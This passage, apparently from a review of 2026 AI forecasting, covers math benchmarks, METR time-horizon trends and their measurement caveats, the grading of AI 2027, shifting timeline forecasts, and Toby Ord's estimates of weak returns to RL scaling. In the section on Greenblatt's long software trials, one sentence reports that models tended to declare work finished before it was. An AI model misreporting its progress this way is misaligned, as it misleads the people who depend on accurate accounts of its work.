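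Announcements have the opposite weakness, because they usually leave out failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call them "a numerator without a denominator" in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Announcements also tend to omit the cost and the amount of human help, and often leave unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. To measure a success rate, the researchers chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other systems solved none.

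First Proof, a project run with mathematicians, tests something in between. It uses ten research problems that people have already solved in at most 12 pages, and experts grade the AI systems' proofs. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that in June the best model solved six or seven. In October First Proof (2026) gave each system 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that runs on top of Astra, solved nine.

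GPT-6 Astra's results can therefore be set side by side:

| Test | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | a correct answer to a research-level problem | 98% |
| First Proof, October | a proof of a result that people have already proved | 70% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | a proof or disproof that nobody has found | 3% |

All three tests cover research-level mathematics, yet Astra scored 98% on one and 3% on another. A forecaster who had predicted the 98% exactly in 2024 would still have had to guess how well the model would do on the other two. The 3% also does not measure what the best systems can do, because OpenAI found its Navier–Stokes proof with a stronger internal model and without a $300 limit.

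In First Proof, a system built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 solved none of the ten problems. The reviewers thought the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then ten months old. That is a much longer lag than the roughly four months Epoch AI found for open models on general benchmarks.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the RL compute behind these results, but more is known about inference. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result in the company's October release took about as much compute as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, which is surprisingly little for a new theorem. At First Proof, Astra alone cost $36 for all ten problems, while ProofCouncil cost $1,888, or 52 times as much, and solved two more. Some of that improvement may have come from better software rather than additional inference.

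### The 2026 forecasts

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work. The survey closed on 25 January, but its forecasts run to the end of December, so there are no final results yet.

Most of Cotra's own forecasts from the same month that can already be checked were too low. She expected the top ECI score to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, above her forecast even after subtracting two or three points for the scale's upward drift. She also expected about 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, and Astra has since scored 98% on the harder fourth tier.

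The accuracy of Cotra's less numerical forecasts varied more. In August, Planned Obsolescence rated mathematics "clearly well ahead" of her predictions and video games slightly ahead. Claude had completed two Pokémon games, one of them in about 50 hours. Video production and practical organisation were roughly on schedule. Cotra was unsure whether an AI could yet arrange a child's birthday party for 20 guests from start to finish, and she was confident that none could arrange a wedding for 100. Unlike a proof, which a computer can check line by line, a wedding depends on caterers, photographers and guests who change their minds, and a model gets only one attempt.

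## Forecasts of how long a task AI can complete

Models reach the top of most benchmarks within a few years, so longer-range forecasts need a scale with no maximum. METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known attempt at one. In March 2025, METR reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which gave forecasters a simple trend to extrapolate. Models then improved faster than the trend, and by spring 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure them.

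### Seven months or four

METR fitted three curves to the length of tasks that models released between early 2019 and March 2025 could complete. An exponential curve, on which every doubling takes the same time, fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. The growth rate was less certain than the curve's shape, because models since 2024 had improved faster than the long-run average and it was unclear whether that would last. In August 2025, Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

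The difference becomes large within two years. o3 had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes when OpenAI released it in April 2025. Extending that figure by eight and twenty months gives these forecasts:

| Doubling time | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 3.4 hours | 11 hours |
| Four months | 6.1 hours | 49 hours |

The next table applies the same calculation to the release dates of later models. METR measured the first two on its original set of tasks and the last two on the revised set it introduced in January 2026.

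| Model | Release | Measured horizon | Seven-month forecast | Four-month forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 3.2 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 4.0 hours | 8.2 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 hours or more | 4.9 hours | 11.6 hours |

GPT-5's time horizon almost exactly matched the slower path. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by then, if developers greatly scaled up RL and got large training runs to work. He wrote that the scale-up happened but produced no very large jumps. He judged progress on this measure in 2025 to be about 50% faster than the historical rate.

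Three months later, Opus 4.5 was close to the faster path, and Opus 4.6 then exceeded both. Opus 4.6 reached an 11-hour horizon ten months before the December 2026 date projected from the seven-month doubling time. Forecasts based on the long-run average were therefore much too low, at least for these tasks.

### How much the measurements can bear

The comparison in the table is less exact than it looks because METR revised its set of tasks. It added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones, which raised its estimate of recent growth. A forum post on the change, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

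METR also found that its procedure for fitting each model's success curve mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This moved the midpoint toward longer tasks for strong models and tended to move it toward shorter tasks for weak ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. METR corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 dropped from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes.

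Other modelling choices affect the estimate more than the correction did. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a researcher recalculated the Opus 4.6 figure in several ways. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving those out cut the horizon by 40%. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. The researcher suspected that the drop simply showed how much a few tasks can change the result.

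Human completion times are another source of error. The researcher estimated that four in five timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When METR has no successful attempt and someone has to estimate the length, the margin widens to a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. A model that solves these tasks then gets credit for longer tasks than it actually completed.

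The table shows the growth since o3 that each choice implies. The last column assumes that o3's figure stays the same. This is roughly fair because leaving out the public tasks usually changed other models' horizons by 5% to 10%, and errors in task length had little effect on models before Opus 4.5.

| Calculation for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Implied doubling time since o3 |
|---|---|---|
| First published figure | 14 h 30 min | 3.0 months |
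| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min | 3.3 months |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 4.2 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 4.3 months |
| Both adjustments | 5 h 20 min | 5.4 months |

Every version gives a doubling time shorter than seven months. The lowest horizon figure happens to match the bottom of METR's 95% confidence interval for the model, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The evidence that growth sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon, although o3's measurement also has a margin of error.

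In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too long or all too short. The analysis did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

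The second analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tested whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard for a model. It refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. o3 was already beyond this range, so the finding does not explain the rapid growth since then and, if anything, makes the later doublings more impressive than the earlier ones.

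METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable because so few tasks are long enough to test them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in METR's set that should take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. A better model could improve only on the few that remain, and those may be unusual in ways unrelated to length. Models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours would therefore get nearly the same results. The figure of 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview is best read as meaning that its horizon is too long for these tasks to measure.

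### The surprise of early 2026

Cotra had made her forecast on 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 was the best model METR had measured. Extending the average growth rate since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised that to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. METR published its result for Opus 4.6 five weeks later. By early March, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December, and she guessed more than 100 hours instead.

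Cotra also questioned whether such a number would mean much. Debugging one failing test is an hour's work that several people can't usefully share. But a project that takes one person six months is usually a collection of smaller jobs, so several models that can each do two weeks' work might complete it together. She expected this to work only partly, because dividing a large project well is itself a long and difficult task.

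Greenblatt described a bigger surprise in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He had expected models to manage software tasks about four times as long as METR's figures suggested, provided that a program could easily check the work and it needed few new ideas. By March he thought the factor was around 20, and possibly over 100. He put the 50% horizon on such work between a month and several years.

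Greenblatt explains that easy checking helps in two ways. It lets developers reward the model for correct work during training, and it lets the trained model write and run its own tests, fix whatever fails and repeat. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it. Greenblatt had not properly accounted for this double effect, and he thought the second benefit mattered more.

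By the same reasoning, the horizon could grow faster than exponentially. A model that reliably finds and fixes its own mistakes can keep working until its budget runs out. Past some point, moving from a two-month project to a four-month one takes hardly any new ability, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Greenblatt believed this had already begun for software tasks that are easy to check.

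He tried it himself on two software projects that he estimated would take people 3 to 30 years. With one or two hours of written guidance and some reminders, the models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result beat or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects and fell short in others. The code was poor, and the models tended to report the work as finished before it was.

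The models did much less well on a research task, in which Greenblatt asked them to improve something that experts had already optimised heavily. He judged that they made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their effort on small adjustments and were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue. He still raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

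One researcher ran these trials, kept the tasks private and estimated the person-years himself. Still, the trials show that a single time horizon is a poor description of a model in 2026, since the same systems could be months ahead of METR's measure on one kind of work and well behind it on another.

### Judgement and ordinary work

METR extended its tests again in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work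 that needs judgement than at coding.

In one test, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results fit the limits of RL, since no program can check whether a research question is worthwhile, and finding out may take months.

The day after METR's update, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that horizon charts greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. He estimated METR-style horizons from each model's ECI score and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about the tasks their own staff give to models. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

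Naam's estimate for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies that models could reliably handle tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. He also found that the internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts implied.

Part of this gap is real. METR had found that models do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program scores it. The workers METR times also lack background knowledge, like new hires, so they need longer than an employee who knows the code. A task that METR rates at two hours may take that employee far less time.

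Naam's ratios probably still overstate the gap. They compare internal measurements with horizons that nobody measured, in a range where METR distrusts even its direct results. Greenblatt had estimated in the spring that horizons on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's set. People also sometimes ask a model for things that cannot be done, and if more than a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect model could not reach an 80% success rate. Naam responded to that objection, and to the suggestion that Anthropic, which had published less of this kind of data, might be far ahead.

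### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, was the boldest detailed forecast of the period. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models can replace its best programmers by March 2027 and lead to superintelligence by the end of that year. It gives dates and numbers for many of the intermediate steps. Not everyone who wrote it considered it the most likely outcome. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave 2030 as his median estimate for the arrival of a superhuman programmer.

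*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is the AI 2027 authors' own assessment of their scenario's first year. It measures how fast events progressed relative to the scenario. At a pace of 0.65, the world takes ten months to reach the point the scenario reached in six and a half.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
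| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The clearest forecasting error was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise 13 percentage points from 72% in a few months, but it rose by 2.5 points. Respondents to AI Digest's survey also overestimated scores on this benchmark.

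Averaged across categories, the pace was between 58% and 66%, which the authors summarised as roughly 65%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figure because they considered what a given amount of compute can achieve more uncertain. That is sensible for a forecast about capability, but the 65% figure depends partly on their judgement about weighting.

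The authors graded progress on time horizons against two curves, using the 80% horizon rather than the 50% one. Progress was slightly faster than a central path from their forecasting model (a grade of 1.04) but about a third slower than the curve they published in 2025 (0.66). The model produces many possible paths, and the relevant ones are those on which the superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario. The published curve was meant to show such a path, but the graph contained an error, and the curve rose faster than a typical path with that arrival date. The authors did not explain in their grading how the error arose.

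Readers at the time had only the published curve. In August 2025, tdo reported in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another user replied that the curve reached four hours by the end of the year and that he could not see any model getting there. He was right, since even Opus 4.6, released the following February, had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. The 0.66 is a fair grade for the forecast people saw, although the model of AI progress behind it deserves the 1.04.

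The central path reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. No one can check this directly, because the longest of METR's older tasks takes 30 hours. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for September, though he considered that figure far too generous as a guide to real work. It would have to double more than twice in four months to reach 120 hours.

The scenario's descriptive predictions were more accurate than its numerical ones. It correctly predicted that in 2025 agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programming. In summer 2026 the forecasters raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. The estimate rose partly because they dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had been far off.

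### The authors' moving dates

The AI Futures Project moved its own forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. These forecasts are mostly for the "automated coder," a system so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By the end of 2025, Lifland's median for this was early 2032, later than his original date for the somewhat more demanding superhuman programmer. Daniel Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

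Evidence about how much AI sped up work was one reason for caution. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping software research in early 2025. In a METR trial from that period, open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools.

Forecasts moved earlier again in early 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's revised tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend since 2024. Both had assumed that the time horizon doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now used four months and Lifland four and a half. Because Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

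These dates still depended heavily on growth speeding up further, which is the part of the argument with the least data behind it. Going from 70 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes almost 11 doublings. If each doubling took four months, AI would not reach 2,000 hours until autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median.

That summer, the group acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about how fast the doublings would shorten. It began to give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 would take a little over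 four doublings, or 21 months, which again pointed to the first half of 2028. The threshold for an automated coder is clearer for uplift than for the time horizon, but estimates of current uplift are based largely on surveys and personal judgment.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

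The change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and was not prompted by a new time horizon. The assessment estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Nine months earlier, they had graded progress at 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The two comparisons measure different things, so they do not contradict each other, but the newer one covers a single company and is less certain than a single estimate suggests. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

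## Toby Ord's estimate of weak returns to reinforcement learning

Most forecasters predicted what models would be able to do by a given date, but in October 2025 Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, examined how much improvement developers were getting for their compute. He estimated that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute improves a model far less than letting it think ten times as long. He also predicted that developers would soon run out of cheap ways to scale RL.

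### Two slopes

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* starts from o1's two launch charts, one for training compute and one for thinking compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord judged that each axis covered a hundredfold increase. In November he published a revised version with a labelled copy of the charts, which confirmed his estimate.

Over that hundredfold range, more thinking raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute and about 16 for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, which gives two log-linear equations:

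gain from inference = 30 × log10(increase in inference compute)

gain from RL = 15 × log10(increase in RL compute)

RL compute must increase by the square of the increase in inference compute to produce the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

Suppose a model scores 50% when it writes 10,000 tokens per problem, and would score 65% at the same length with ten times the RL. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 30 points, the original model could also gain those 15 points by writing about 3.2 times as many tokens, which is half an order of magnitude. So ten times the RL improves the score about as much as tripling the answer length. The developer pays for the RL once but for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

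OpenAI's launch chart for o3 provides a second estimate of how much accuracy improves with RL compute. On another version of the AIME, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute, or about 15.5 points per tenfold increase. If answers also grew longer during that training, as R1-Zero's did, the gain from RL alone was even smaller.

### Checks on later models

OpenAI also published charts that compare its models at several answer lengths. Since o3 had about ten times the RL compute of o1, under Ord's rule it should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. Ord found that it did, and that GPT-5 matched o3's scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond with about a third of the tokens.

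The comparison of o1 with o3 is a real test because OpenAI had disclosed the tenfold increase in RL compute. Other changes between the two models may also have saved tokens, in which case the extra RL alone cut token use by less than a factor of three. The comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is much weaker evidence. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so Ord could say only that the gap would fit another tenfold increase. The pattern is also less regular on METR's software tasks. Ord noted in his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 on these tasks at small token budgets.

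Ord had already studied the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Epoch AI had divided Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains over Claude 3.5 Sonnet about equally between training and longer thinking, but even with extended thinking turned off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, therefore compared the two at equal answer lengths:

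| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond. The share of the AIME gain attributed to longer answers is probably too high, because Ord fitted a straight line to scores near the bottom of the scale. He found that with any S-curve, most of the gain would still come from longer answers. He thought the same comparison between successive reasoning models was even more important, but outsiders lack the data to make it.

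### A millionfold increase for one GPT generation

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord also needed to convert pretraining compute into inference compute. Pretraining compute had grown about 100-fold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggested that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about 1,000 times as much inference. Ord squared that figure to convert it to RL compute, which gives a millionfold increase for the equivalent of one GPT generation.

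The RL figure of a million is the least certain number in the argument. It comes from applying a result from other systems to reasoning models and then squaring it, which magnifies any error. If the true inference figure were 300 instead of 1,000, the RL figure would fall to 90,000.

Ord thought scaling RL had still been worthwhile because developers had started with so little of it. He estimated that they had raised RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He calculated that this first millionfold increase improved models as much as a whole GPT generation.

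The next increases cost much more. In this table, pretraining compute is fixed at 1, and each row has ten times the RL compute of the row above:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimated that each step brings the same benefit as tripling the length of answers. He used the first two rows to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, and xAI's launch chart suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row. A further millionfold increase from there would require a million data centres the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Training the model would use as much electricity as the world uses in five years.

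### What Ord predicted

In October Ord wrote that there might be "another jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5" if developers scaled up RL by a further factor of ten. He thought this increase would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling," and that most later gains would have to come from longer answers, which raise the cost of every use.

The November version allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL. Ord explained why in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a February 2026 discussion of his essays. He thought leading developers could raise RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute. He thought they could then manage another tenfold increase, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with ten times as much compute as its predecessor.

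By Ord's rule, those two increases together should raise performance as much as making answers ten times as long, or by about 30 points on a test like the AIME. That left room for substantial gains before the "end of the line," so a large improvement in 2026 would not contradict him.

### Whether thinking can replace training

Several readers challenged the argument online, and Ord answered many of them. One pointed out that GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both use the same large amount of inference compute. The reader argued that extra thinking eventually stops helping, and that more training raises the level at which it stops. The reader also asked whether Ord really expected Grok 4's pretrained model, with perhaps 10,000 times less RL, to match the finished Grok 4 if it ran for 100 times as long.

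Ord replied that he had already credited RL with teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. He argued that most of RL's benefit comes through this longer reasoning, so after paying for the training, a developer must pay again whenever the model reasons at length.

That reply defends his view of costs but concedes that the equations hold only over the range where longer thinking still helps. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the most detailed response to Ord, agrees that RL opens up tasks that a model previously could not do with any amount of thinking. For such tasks, there is no exchange rate between RL and inference.

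An experiment that METR (2026) published in July shows the limits of spending more on a weaker model. METR asked agents to improve NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train fastest. It estimated that each 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR remeasured them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although people became the better value at budgets of no more than about $3,000.

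The older models gained nothing from a large budget, as Ord's critic would expect. The newer models' returns also fell sooner than people's do. The experiment does not isolate the effect of RL, since the newer models probably differ in other ways too. Most of the money went on test runs of NanoGPT rather than on the agents' own tokens.

### A shifted curve or a shallower one

Ord connected the weak returns to how little a model learns from each RL attempt, an argument he makes in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model learns from every token, gaining up to about 16 bits of information early on and perhaps 3 bits later. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right, which is at most one bit. On tasks that take people more than an hour, an attempt may run to a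 million tokens.

A reader objected that a constant inefficiency cannot explain a shallow slope. If RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same effect, the log-linear formula becomes:

score = a + b × log10(C / 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log10(C)

The whole line drops by 4*b*, but each tenfold increase still adds *b*. The slope would be lower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

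Ord acknowledged that his explanation did not quite fit, and then found a partial fix. During DeepSeek's RL run, the average answer grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If capability depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with answers of constant length.

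The critic agreed with the calculation but drew a more hopeful conclusion, because developers can limit answer length. He also expected them to spend more on good training tasks as compute became expensive, which should raise the slope. He guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, rather than a million times as much.

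This exchange doesn't change Ord's measured slopes, because he read them from the charts rather than deriving them from the theory. But it removes a reason to expect the same slope in other training runs. If answers getting longer caused much of the problem, the return depends on choices that developers can change.

### Who pays for longer answers

Another objection was that higher costs need not deter users, who will pay more for a model that can finish a week's work than for one that can finish an hour's.

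Ord doubted that willingness to pay could rise fast enough. Many consumers pay about $20 a month, or just under $1 a day. If the equivalent of a GPT generation takes 1,000 times as much inference, the same use would cost nearly $1,000 a day. He thought typical consumers would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future. After that one tenfold increase, inference per question could grow only as fast as computing became cheaper. He allowed that some businesses, such as those in software, might pay 100 or 1,000 times as much, though he was sceptical.

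Business demand in 2026 was stronger than that scepticism suggests. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May. Its gross margin on serving models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, so it was not growing by selling below cost. The rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since coding agents took off in December. These figures do not show that customers paid more for each task. Ord had argued that AI companies covered earlier cost increases by finding more users and uses, and they may have continued to do so.

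### One company and one test

Ord's RL slope comes entirely from OpenAI's results on versions of the AIME. The inference slope has broader support, since he found a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI puzzles. He argued that other companies could not be getting notably better returns from RL, because their models were about as good as OpenAI's. This argument is weak because two companies can reach the same score with very different amounts of RL, as xAI and OpenAI apparently did when Grok 4 tied with o3.

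Epoch AI considered the data too limited for strong conclusions and warned that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders cannot see. It pointed to open experiments in which one RL algorithm had more than twice the slope of another. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, but a similar doubling would overturn Ord's comparison, because RL would then match inference at 30 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15.

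OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently for o1 and o3, because it was a small part of the training cost. Epoch AI thought algorithms and training tasks had probably improved a good deal since then. Ord's figure of 10,000 is therefore best treated as an estimate for OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025.

### Tokens and cost in 2026

Newer models need fewer tokens to reach an old score. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each scored about 27% on FrontierMath:

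| Model | Release | Reasoning setting | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | high | 43 million |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | low | 5 million |

The number of tokens fell by a factor of almost nine in eight months. Each GPT-5.2 token costs more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. If RL alone had caused the drop in tokens, Ord's rule would imply about 74 times as much RL compute. But o4-mini was a small model, and a larger model can do more with each token, so RL cannot account for the whole drop.

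Epoch AI drew on several kinds of evidence to estimate, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At the tenfold rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Cheaper hardware, small models that learn from large ones, and training that shortens answers all contribute. For example, Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

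These savings weaken but do not refute Ord's claim that the cost of inference is a lasting burden. He was writing mainly about the price of a new capability when it first appears, and that price can rise even as last year's capabilities get cheaper.

The evidence on the frontier is harder to interpret. In his December essay, Ord used a METR chart of performance against spending to calculate what each model costs per hour of human work it replaces. At their most economical, o3 cost about $40 an hour and Grok 4 about 40 cents, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limits of their abilities, the models cost far more, at $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 and $350 for o3. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called "moderate evidence" that such costs were rising exponentially. He warned that the sample was small and that METR had estimated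 the OpenAI models' costs from the price of o1.

In a 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, which Wiblin lists among his sources, the analyst reached the opposite conclusion. Models completed tasks near their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and this ratio did not trend upward across successive models. Even when the analyst counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

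The difference comes mostly from the dollar amount each calculation divides. Ord divided the spending limit a model needs to reach its full time horizon by that horizon. But the limit has to cover the longest tasks the model solves, which take people several times as long as the horizon. For GPT-5, the limit under his method is more than $10 per task, whereas the model's successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29.

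The reanalysis better estimates the cost of a typical success. Counting only successes favours cheap tasks, but including the failures did not produce an upward trend either. This is fairly strong evidence against Ord's suggestion that unsustainable spending caused METR's trend.

The models of late 2026 provide mixed evidence for Ord's prediction. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved a record ECI score and had the highest cost per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, which fits the prediction. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not fit it. Astra achieved that score with reasoning turned off and with help from OpenAI's memory features.

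Costs can also rise because models are doing bigger jobs. Greenblatt argues, and Epoch AI agrees, that the cost should be compared with what a person would charge for the same work. Few benchmarks report either figure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators publish the price of running each benchmark, which would make Ord's prediction much easier to check.

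### Returns to compute and the pace of progress

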